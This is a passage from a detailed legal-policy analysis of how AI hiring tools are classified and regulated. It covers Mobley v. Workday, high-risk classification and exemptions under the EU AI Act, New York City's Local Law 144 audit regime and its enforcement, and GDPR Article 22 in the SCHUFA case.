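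A US court may also hold a vendor responsible under much older law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that used its software, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screened applicants through the software and been rejected every time. Federal discrimination law treats an employer's "agent" as an employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for northern California let the case go ahead on that basis. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency.

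Lin's reasoning depended on what the employers had delegated. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did a traditional part of hiring by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had made the decision. Lin distinguished such tools from software that only applies an employer's own criteria. At that stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Workday was the employers' agent or that it had discriminated.

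To apply Lin's test to the hiring tool, an auditor would have to find out whose judgement produced each rejection. The software company looks like an ordinary supplier if the supermarket chose the criteria and the tool only applied them, but more like an agent if the company's model determined what counted as a good applicant and sent the rejections itself. The configuration history and the times of the rejections would help the auditor tell, though the software company may hold much of that data. Under the EU definitions, the software company starts out as the provider either way, because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name.

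### Are roles the easiest term to apply?

In an ordinary sale, roles are the easiest part of the AI Act to check, since an inspector can photograph a logo and demand a contract. If one company sells a finished recruitment tool and another uses it as instructed, two inspectors with the same papers should nearly always name the same provider and deployer.

A single firm can hold several roles for the same system. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent's provider may also be its deployer, and another firm may be the provider of the underlying model. This makes the paperwork longer but doesn't make the roles unclear, because a firm with two roles has two sets of duties and the inspector can check both. An inspector would be wrong to assume that a firm is only a deployer because a contract calls it a "customer."

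Roles are hard to assign when they depend on purpose. Under route (c), whether a company is the provider depends on whether the system has become high-risk. That depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's own documents, so an inspector has to know who the provider is to know whose documents count. The inspector can probably resolve this by using the first seller's materials as a baseline and comparing them with what the current user does.

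The documents may also be missing. An agent might call a web search service halfway through a task, and Schnurr notes that the company running the service may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system, let alone have signed an agreement. Schnurr also observes that the Act does not appear to require a company that changes a system to tell the original provider. The software company's files could therefore list the supermarket as an ordinary customer long after it had become a provider.

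A mistake about roles can also send a case to the wrong authority. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments (Council of the European Union, 2026), the AI Office also has sole oversight when two companies in the same corporate group make the model and the system. National authorities still oversee deployers outside the group. If the software company belonged to the same group as the maker of its language model, the AI Office would examine the software company and the national inspector would deal with the supermarket.

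In the original example the two companies are unrelated, so the inspector can write to both. It makes sense to ask each for the contract, the branding, the instructions for use and the current settings before deciding which is the provider.

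## Deciding whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act

After identifying which company provided the hiring tool, the inspector decides whether the tool is high-risk. If it isn't, neither the software company nor the supermarket chain has any of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

The main guidance on whether a system is high-risk is still a draft. The European Commission published it on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have adopted one. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, but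 Secure Privacy is probably right that inspectors will start from them and that a provider who departs from them will need to document good reasons.

Suppose the software company sells its hiring tool in three versions:

- The filing version copies names, dates, qualifications and past jobs from each CV into a database that recruiters can search.
- The summary version writes about 20 words on each applicant, which the recruiter sees above the CV.
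- The ranking version is the original tool, which scores applicants and lists them in order.

All three could run on the same language model and read the same CVs.

### Products and listed uses

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law regulates, or is such a product itself, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) cover this route separately. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also narrowed Article 6(1). A third-party assessment no longer counts if the product needs it only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. AI in a wireless speaker could stop being high-risk for that reason. None of the three hiring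 tools is part of a regulated product, so the inspector turns to Annex III.

Annex III names eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and border control, but only the uses listed under each area are high-risk. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular" for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission interprets recruitment broadly, as starting when an employer begins looking for candidates, even before any formal procedure, and lasting until the contract.

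Some tools that affect hiring are not on the Act's high-risk list. A program that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is not listed if the jobseeker runs it and only the jobseeker sees the results, but an employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is. The two could use identical code, but an inspector can fairly easily find out who operates each one and who receives its output.

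The ranking version is clearly a recruitment tool. The filing version is harder to classify because the European Commission gives two answers. It lists a tool that organises CV information in a searchable database among the systems that fall under point 4(a) but qualify for an exemption. It also writes that software displaying "unaltered employment history" may fall outside the list. The filing version is not high-risk on either reading, but the provider of an exempt system has to write an assessment and register the system, while the provider of an unlisted one has to do neither. Two inspectors could therefore agree that the tool is not high-risk but disagree about whether the company broke the law by not registering it.

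### Intended purpose and disclaimers

A system is covered by the list only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. The provider has to decide this before the first sale, and the European Commission notes that the system need not be in use yet. An inspector who arrives two years later therefore needs the sales material from the launch, such as archived web pages and demonstration scripts.

Suppose the terms of service for the summary version forbid customers to use it for selecting candidates, but a sales video shows a recruiter reading three summaries and inviting two of the applicants to interview. The disclaimer fails because the video promotes the forbidden use, as with the chatbot whose advertising showed it comparing applicants. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's general principles sets out this rule and also requires any limits to be clear, concrete and consistent across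 all the materials.

This is one of the easier parts of the draft to apply, since the inspector only has to compare the terms of service with the video. It also makes relabelling harder, because the company would have to change every document and give up its best sales pitch. Inspectors could still disagree about how much evidence is enough. If the brochure is careful but one salesperson emailed a customer promising "the best applicants first", one inspector might treat the email as part of the overall presentation and another as a stray remark.

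The European Commission's legal position is weaker for general-purpose systems. Intended purpose means the use the provider specified, so a chatbot company that only failed to exclude recruitment could argue that it never specified recruitment. The counterargument is that advertising a product for everything does specify a very wide use. The EU's Court of Justice may have to settle this. The dispute matters less for a tool that only handles job applications, because the company can hardly claim that it is meant for something else.

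Keeping a person involved doesn't take a tool off the high-risk list either. In paragraph 70, the European Commission explains that human involvement cannot change a system's intended area or purpose, and that the Act requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider can exempt a listed system if it can show that the system meets one of four conditions and doesn't profile anyone. The exemption is not available for AI in regulated products. The European Commission illustrates the conditions with examples from several areas:

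| Condition | What qualifies | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking, or marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different result |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking anonymised hiring records for inconsistencies | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
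| (d) Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the individual case |

Whether a tool that writes job descriptions is high-risk can depend on who chooses the qualifications. If a recruiter has already chosen them, the tool performs a narrow procedural task. If the tool comes up with them itself, the European Commission considers it high-risk, because those requirements affect who gets the job. An inspector could check who chose the qualifications by comparing the recruiter's input with the tool's output in the logs.

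A system needs to meet only one condition to be exempt. In paragraph 88, the European Commission writes that there is no separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk. It also insists there that the conditions be read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The Commission wants them read in light of the opening words of Article 6(3), under which an exempt system does not "materially influence" the outcome of decisions. Recital 53 of the Act explains that such a system has no impact on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome.

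Two careful inspectors could disagree about whether a hiring tool is high-risk. One might find that the tool performs a narrow procedural task and stop there, relying on the statement that there is no separate assessment. The other might agree about the task but also ask whether the tool changes who gets hired, relying on the instruction to read the conditions in light of material influence.

The vocabulary in the European Commission's draft doesn't help auditors. The recruitment chapter alone describes systems that influence decisions "materially", "appreciably" and "meaningfully". The Commission never explains the difference, and in several examples it applies "meaningfully" and "materially" to the same system as if they were synonyms. Read charitably, the words set different thresholds. A tool would then be on the list if it influences hiring appreciably, and lose the exemption if it does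 so materially, so tools between the two thresholds would be listed but exempt.

The European Commission gives inspectors one way to decide unclear cases. Under paragraph 71, the provider has to demonstrate that a condition is met. Together with the narrow reading, this means real doubt should count against the exemption. The same paragraph allows human involvement as evidence, but only of what the task is. For example, a promise that a recruiter will approve every ranking doesn't help the provider, but it does help if the recruiter finishes the shortlist before the tool starts and the tool only corrects the wording of the invitations.

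A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. A tool that reads CVs always processes personal data automatically, so an inspector only has to decide whether it evaluates personal aspects of the applicants. The European Commission takes evaluation to include a prediction, assessment or judgement, for example of someone's reliability or ability to do a task. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling.

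The rule on profiling covers recruiters as well as applicants. A tool that checks recruiters' decisions against past patterns could meet condition (c), but the European Commission would still deny it the exemption if it also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics.

### Filing, summarising and ranking applications

Under the draft, the three versions of the hiring tool come out like this:

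| Step | Filing | Summary | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a regulated product? | No | No | No |
| Intended for a listed use? | Probably | Very likely | Yes |
| Meets one of the four conditions? | Yes, unless the search ranks people | Disputed | No |
| Profiles people? | No | If it judges them | Yes |
| What the provider must do | Write an assessment and register | The same, or all the high-risk duties | All the high-risk duties |

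The filing version closely matches an example that the European Commission exempts. The Commission describes that example as a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a), but cites condition (d). The slip doesn't affect the system's classification, and the Commission accepts that both conditions can apply to one task, but the slip is awkward for a provider who has to name the right condition in the assessment.

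A filing tool could lose the exemption because of its search box. Suppose that 300 people apply and a recruiter searches for "forklift". If the 60 results appear in order of arrival, the tool is still only filing. If they appear with the "best match" first, as many search tools do by default, the tool has ranked the applicants. In an example about visa files, the European Commission withholds the exemption from a tool that ranks documents "in a manner that evaluates" them. One inspector might say that counting how often a word appears doesn't evaluate anyone. Another might object that the recruiter reads only the first ten names. They can agree on the facts by running the search and reading the sorting rule, and the company could resolve the disagreement by sorting by date.

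A filing tool can also exclude applicants by mistake. If it overlooks the forklift licence on 5% of the CVs that mention one, 3 of the 60 licensed applicants never appear in the search and lose their chance, as they would if the tool had scored them zero. But the four conditions concern what the provider intends the system to do, so an error rate presumably doesn't change the class.

The version that summarises CVs is the hardest of the three to classify. The European Commission's recruitment examples don't include such a tool, and an inspector can reasonably argue either that it is high-risk or that it isn't.

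The argument for the exemption is that the summary comes before the recruiter's assessment and doesn't replace it. Recital 53 lists indexing, searching and processing files as preparatory tasks, and the European Commission has few concerns about tools that present facts without "evaluative weight".

One argument against treating a CV summary as preparatory is that it determines which facts the recruiter sees first, and perhaps which facts the recruiter sees at all. In paragraph 108, the European Commission accepts an output that informs a human assessment as preparatory only if it is a general input, such as relevant legal provisions found by a tool that does not analyse the case at hand. A CV summary is about one applicant. The Commission also treats "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" as high-risk, and a summary can come close to being one.

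Much depends on the wording. Here are two summaries that the tool might write from the same CV:

- "Cashier 2021–23, warehouse assistant 2024, forklift licence, available at weekends."
- "Reliable retail worker with solid experience, though out of work since 2024."

The second one calls the applicant "reliable", which is an assessment of a person and therefore profiling, so the inspector can rule out the exemption without measuring any influence. The first contains only facts, but somebody or something selected them and may have left out others from the CV, such as a language certificate or two years of caring for a parent. One inspector would probably exempt the first, but another might not.

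An inspector can narrow the disagreement by running 200 CVs through a working copy of the tool and counting the summaries that contain a judgement. One such summary looks like a fault, but 60 would mean that the manual's promise of "facts only" is not a credible description of the product. The European Commission sets no threshold between the two. Because the burden of proof is on the provider, the sensible approach is to exempt summaries that fill fixed fields with facts from the CV and to treat free prose as high-risk unless the provider has test results showing that it contains no judgements. Some harmless products would be classified as high-risk, but their makers could switch to fixed fields.

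"Materially influence" is still hard to apply, because a product's influence depends on how recruiters use it. Recruiters at one supermarket chain may open every CV, while those at another may read only the summaries. The provider has to classify the product before either chain buys it, so it gets the same class for both. The inspector therefore has to rely on the intended conditions of use, such as a manual that tells recruiters to open a CV only when the summary looks promising.

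Inspectors should rarely disagree about the ranking version. Under paragraph 93, attributing a score or ranking is more than a narrow procedural task, and under paragraph 108, a tool that evaluates the individual case does more than prepare for an assessment. The European Commission includes almost the same product among its high-risk examples because the scores and rankings are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though the recruiters can override the results.

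The software company might try to split the ranking version into separate modules that extract skills, compare them with the job advertisement, and sort the results. Under paragraph 75, the European Commission judges the combination as one system if the joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The extraction module would be exempt if the company sold it alone as a filing tool, but not as part of the ranking tool. To check, the inspector needs a diagram of which module sends data to which.

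Some filing functions are hard to classify even with the diagram. Under paragraph 76, a function linked to a high-risk system stays exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence a case. But the European Commission also accepts tasks as preparatory because they add structure to the inputs of a later assessment. If the supermarket chain buys a filing tool from one vendor and a sorting program from another, the database is both a filing system for recruiters and the input to a ranking, and the first vendor may not know about the second.

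Inspectors could settle many of these cases faster with the profiling rule than by arguing about whether a system would "materially influence" a decision. The European Commission gives nine examples of high-risk recruitment systems, and it relies on profiling for only one of them, a background-check tool that produces risk scores. For most of the others, including one that scores applicants' answers in an online test, it relies on how much they influence the decision. But scoring someone's answers to judge their suitability is profiling under the Commission's own definition, and an inspector can see the score on the screen. Some cases would be harder, since a provider can hide a judgement in the order of a list.

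### The written assessment, registration and Article 80

A provider that uses the exemption has to document its assessment before selling the system. The European Commission expects the document to state the system's intended purpose, why the system is on the list, which condition applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. For the filing version, this could fit on a page. An inspector can ask for the document at any time and compare each statement with a working copy of the tool.

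The provider also has to register the exempt system in the EU database. The European Union kept this duty in 2026, calling registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but it removed the requirement to enter a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the countries where the provider sells the system. An outsider can therefore look up which condition the software company relies on, but not why it thinks the condition applies. The authorities can still request the full assessment.

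Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority evaluates an exempt system when it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If the authority confirms this, it requires the provider to bring the system into compliance. It can also impose a penalty if the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the rules, which requires evidence of motive. An email saying "call it filing or we'll need a conformity assessment" would be strong evidence. A company that had written a careful argument that its summaries don't materially influence anyone might have to reclassify the tool but would have a good defence against the penalty.

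Article 80 applies to systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3). A provider who decides that its system was never on the list leaves no assessment and no database entry. An authority can still investigate with its general powers, but only after it learns of the product, perhaps from a rejected applicant or a competitor. The maker of the filing version therefore has a reason to prefer the reading that puts its tool outside the list. The European Commission could remove that reason by choosing one of its two answers in the final guidelines.

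Some countries may not be ready to carry out these reviews. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that several member states still hadn't appointed authorities for certain AI systems after the amendments came out in July. The rules for listed uses don't apply yet, so there are no Article 80 decisions on hiring tools to learn from.

### Studies of classification

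The best-known attempt to classify real systems is appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, assessed 106 business systems using drafts of the Act, which was not yet final. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been between 18% and 58%. Most of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety.

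These figures are out of date because they predate lawmakers' agreement on the four conditions. The 40% shows that people who wanted to classify the systems, and had time to do it, often could not. But appliedAI itself judged which systems were "unclear", so the figure doesn't measure how often two independent experts would disagree.

The 2026 draft would probably reduce the share of hiring tools whose classification is unclear. The European Commission now exempts interview scheduling, checks of professional accreditations and acknowledgement emails, and it also says how to classify scoring and ranking. Most of the remaining doubt concerns products that summarise or search, which are among the most common uses of language models.

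More recently, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino et al., 2025) tested whether language models could reproduce legal experts' judgements about compliance with the Act. The researchers used a language model to generate 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, and the experts marked whether each system violated particular articles. These judgements come after the decision about whether a system is high-risk, when everyone already accepts that the high-risk requirements apply.

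A comparable test of Article 6 would give experts and language models the same product files and ask for a class and a reason. If the researchers used the Commission's own examples, agreement would look excellent, because anyone who had read the draft would know the answers. They would learn more from 100 files that included CV summarisers, databases with a "best match" search and ranking tools assembled from several vendors' parts. Asking for reasons would also show when two experts both answer "not high-risk" but only one of them thinks the provider has to register.

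## Deciding how much a hiring tool influences a decision

No regulator has yet applied the AI Act's phrase "materially influence" to a hiring tool, but New York City has had a similar test in force since July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. These duties apply only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" a person's judgement, and in practice employers themselves decide whether it does.

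Suppose the supermarket chain opens a shop in Brooklyn and hires staff there with the ranking tool. An inspector from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, finds no bias audit on the chain's website. Either the chain has broken the law or the law doesn't apply to it, and the inspector can't tell which from the website.

### The three-part rule

The New York City Administrative Code limits the law to tools that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) adds that a computer must have at least partly chosen the inputs and their relative importance to improve accuracy. This settles a case that the European Commission's guidelines leave in doubt. A logistic regression tool qualifies because software fitted its weights,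 but a points program doesn't if the head of personnel chose the weights.

The rule then defines "substantially assist or replace" with three tests, and a tool needs to meet only one. The examples come from DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023).

| Test | What the employer does | The city's example |
|---|---|---|
| Sole factor | Relies only on the tool's output | Software determines who gets an in-person interview |
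| Top weight | Gives the output more weight than any other criterion | Software and people both score applicants, and the software's score counts for more |
| Overruling | Uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached another way | People pick ten applicants to interview, and software removes those who are not a "good fit" |

### What counts as weight

The top-weight test looks like simple arithmetic. The rule contains no percentages, but suppose three employers use the same tool and combine its score with two scores that recruiters give:

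| Criterion | Employer A | Employer B | Employer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's score | 40% | 30% | One third |
| Interview | 30% | 40% | One third |
| Work experience | 30% | 30% | One third |
| Does the law apply? | Yes | No | No |

The requirement doesn't apply to Employer C because a score that ties with another criterion for the most weight isn't weighted "more than any other criterion". In *New Research*, Consumer Reports also points out this gap. Someone who applies to all three employers gets the same score from the same software, but only Employer A has to publish an audit of the software.

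Employer A could also leave the law's scope without changing anyone's result. It could merge the interview and work experience into one criterion called "recruiter's assessment", worth 60%, or split the tool's score into "skills" and "fit", worth 20% each. An inspector might object that two scores from one tool are one output, but the employer could reply that the rule refers to "a simplified output", in the singular. The merger would be harder to challenge, since nothing in the rule limits how broad a criterion can be.

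A percentage in a formula can also be a poor measure of influence. Say that Employer B's tool spreads applicants widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points, while recruiters give nearly everyone about 70 for both interview and experience, with a standard deviation of 5. If the three scores are unrelated, the variance of the total is

(0.3 × 25)² + (0.4 × 5)² + (0.3 × 5)² = 56.25 + 4 + 2.25 = 62.5.

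The tool accounts for 56.25 of that, or 90%. It largely determines the order of the applicants, yet the law doesn't apply because the tool's nominal weight is 30%. An inspector with the applicants' scores could do this calculation in a few minutes, but "weighted" most naturally refers to the percentage in the employer's formula.

Many employers presumably have no formula for weighing a tool's score against other factors. A recruiter glances at the score, reads the CV and picks someone. If the recruiter says that experience mattered most, the inspector has little evidence to check that claim. It would help if employers kept records of how they used each tool and how else they evaluated people, but DCWP only recommends this as a compliance tip.

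### Cutting 1,000 applicants to 100

Now suppose the Brooklyn shop gets 1,000 applications, and the tool rejects 900 before anyone reads them. Recruiters read the other 100, interview 20 people and hire five, without seeing the scores.

The tool has zero weight in the final choice of five and 100% in the rejection of the 900. The city's rule resolves this by treating each step as a separate decision. To "screen" means to determine whether someone should advance in the hiring process, and DCWP gives the example of an employer that needs an audit even though it uses a tool only for early screening. The tool therefore meets the sole-factor test, and two inspectors should agree on this without discussing weights.

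They could disagree if the chain adds another check at the same stage. Suppose the system also rejects anyone without a work permit, which removes 20 people, while the score removes 880. The phrase "no other factors" is then no longer literally true, so the chain might argue for the top-weight test. But a pass-or-fail check has no percentage weight. The score matters far more if we count the people each check removed, but the permit could be considered more important because applicants without one are rejected whatever their score. The sensible approach is to look only at the 980 people with permits, for whom the score was the sole factor.

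The chain might instead have the tool rank all 1,000 applicants and let recruiters stop reading after the first 100. The ranking alone would then determine whose files a person opened, so the chain would have a weak argument if it claimed that the software rejected nobody. However, the inspector would need access logs to prove that recruiters opened only the first 100 files.

Scanning a bank of CVs and inviting people to apply does fall outside the law, because it is not an employment decision, according to Fox Rothschild's *New NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection FAQ*, a law firm's summary of the city's guidance. The rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job. So the same software that cuts 1,000 names to 100 needs an audit if the 1,000 people applied, but not if the employer found their profiles in a database.

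### How the definition became narrower

The city published a first version of the rule in September 2022, a second that December, and the final one in April 2023. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022), a digital rights group, objected in its comments on the first version that the city's reading was narrower than the statute. That seems right, because in ordinary English a score worth 30% of a hiring decision substantially assists it.

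DCWP said it changed the definition in the second version "to ensure greater focus". Employers and vendors had pressed for narrower duties, and some kept pressing. In a comment preserved on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, one commenter asked the city to strike "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" from the law. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, asked for a health-care exemption and objected to the ten-day notice period. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year. *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, cites a 2024 study of comments on the rule, in which Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool.

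There is still a fair case for the narrower rule. "Substantially assist" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and thousands of employers would otherwise have had to guess what it meant. The city defined it in advance, which gave them something closer to a rule. Employers can apply that rule easily, but it depends on facts about their internal process, which they can rearrange and applicants can't see. This makes it very hard for anyone else to check.

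### Null compliance

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers were following the law about five months after it took effect. They had 155 student investigators search for the audits and notices of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for when outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, because they can't tell whether the law applies. The term describes what the public knows about an employer, which is still either complying or not. The study therefore doesn't show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law.

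They list seven possible reasons why an investigator might find nothing:

- The employer uses no covered tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is out of scope.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish the results.
- It sends its notices by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

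Only some of these are lawful, and an employer that has decided its tool is out of scope may be wrong. Based on missing reports alone, anywhere from zero to 373 of the 391 could be violators.

The sample also has limits. Consumer Reports, which took part in the research, says the list of employers included companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships. Only 267 of the 391 employers had jobs open in the city's jurisdiction when a student looked. Those 267 had 14 audit reports and 12 notices, so the share with an audit is still about 5%. The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, but the researchers then wrote to employers asking them to correct mistakes.

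Employers have a reason to read the law's scope narrowly. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, though the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one system, one applicant or one job posting. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with bad results could help the person suing, so an employer may prefer never to find out what an audit would show.

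Numbers stayed low after the first months. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, had found five companies' published results by the first September. A year later, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) put the figure at around 25 and reported that the city had taken no enforcement action. It also found that some employers had stopped using the tools altogether. That would be a lawful reason to have no audit, and from outside it looks the same as ignoring the law. (California's inventory of government systems, which relies on agencies to classify their own tools, raises a similar problem.)

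### What the published audits contain

The main figure in a New York bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US employment regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In one of the city's examples, white applicants have a ratio of 0.58 on a "culture fit" score, and the employer would only have to publish that ratio to comply.

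Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared from its website before the researchers could verify their data.

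A recurring problem was missing demographic data. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city's rule lets auditors leave them out of the calculation as long as the audit gives their number. Gerchick and colleagues found that the tools could often violate the four-fifths rule once the missing people are taken into account. An invented example shows how:

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
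|---|---|---|---|
| Those who stated their sex | 200 of 400 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.90 |
| The 200 others, if half are women | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | Not in the audit |
| Everyone | 260 of 500 (52%) | 190 of 500 (38%) | 0.73 |

The audit would report 0.90. The split in the middle row is deliberately unfavourable. The real split might make no difference, but nobody reading the audit can tell whether it does.

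They also criticise the audits for using metrics that don't match how employers use the tools. Where a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of the 1,000 Brooklyn applicants are women, and 250 women and 250 men score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. But the chain keeps only the top 100 applicants. If those are 35 women and 65 men, the ratio of selection rates is 35 / 65, or about 0.54. An auditor would report 0.54 if they treated the software as a selection tool, but 1.0 if they treated it as a scoring tool.

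Most published results look good. In the 13 audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be mostly fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them or kept their audits private. Null compliance makes it impossible to tell which explanation is right.

According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, some auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law's room for interpretation would let bad actors pick favourable figures. The data is hard to get partly because the law places its duties on employers, while vendors usually hold the model and its training data. The supermarket chain can hire an auditor, but it can't hand over files that only the software company has.

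### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

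This is about as close as any AI law has come to the agreement test, in which two auditors examine the same files. If the 17 problems belonged to 17 different companies, including the one the city had caught, the two reviews would agree on 16 of the 32 companies. Kappa would be about 0.06, barely better than chance. The true figure could be higher, since one company can have several problems.

The low agreement says little about "substantially assist or replace", however. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that all 32 companies had already published audits, so they had in effect accepted that the law applied to them. The problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. (Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that sells these audits.)

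Much of the failure was in procedure. DLA Piper reports that the city didn't use its formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews or consult its own technology office. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. In one test, according to Timko and Schmidt, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer.

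Better procedure would fix some of the law's problems and leave others untouched:

| Problem | Cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints don't reach the agency | Procedure | Training hotline staff |
| Reviewers miss faults in published audits | Procedure | Using the workbook and technical staff |
| The city looks only at companies that have published audits | Mostly procedure | Asking other employers for their records |
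| A tool at 30% needs no audit, and one at 40% does | Definition | A different rule |
| Applicants can't tell whether a tool is covered | Definition | A test that depends on something applicants can see |

The city's reliance on complaints belongs partly in both groups. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, DCWP invites people to report an employer that used a covered tool without an audit. But a rejected applicant would have to know that the software existed and that it outweighed everything else, so even a perfect complaint system would receive few complaints.

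Sources disagree on whether the city can investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The Comptroller's view looks stronger, since DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas. On that view, null compliance is a greater obstacle for the public than for the city. If the Brooklyn shop has a scoring formula, a DCWP inspector could demand it and settle the matter.

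The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will use interviews and demonstrations of tools, for example, and track whether companies renew their audits each year. It declined to look into why it gets so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. It also told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though under this law there would be little evidence whether or not employers were complying.

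The three-part rule does not seem to have changed in 2026. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees, but doesn't redefine them for employers. Enforcement may still become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the enforcement agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a bigger budget and a new research and analytics division, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The agency's proposed new rules concern hidden fees and customer-service chatbots.

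### "Solely" and "substantially replace"

Two other laws use influence tests that don't depend on percentages. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid the restriction by having an employee press the final button.

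In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that people would otherwise be less protected, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to do so.

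An inspector can examine the last point by counting how many low scorers are rejected. Suppose 900 applicants to the supermarket chain score below 60 and 891 of them, or 99%, get no interview. The chain then appears to draw strongly on the score, so the software company may be the one making an automated decision. The count isn't conclusive, because recruiters who read every CV carefully might have rejected the same 891 people. To check, the inspector could have recruiters assess a sample of applications with the scores hidden and see how often their choices change. The court set no threshold, so inspectors could still disagree about a tool if 70% of its low scorers get no interview.

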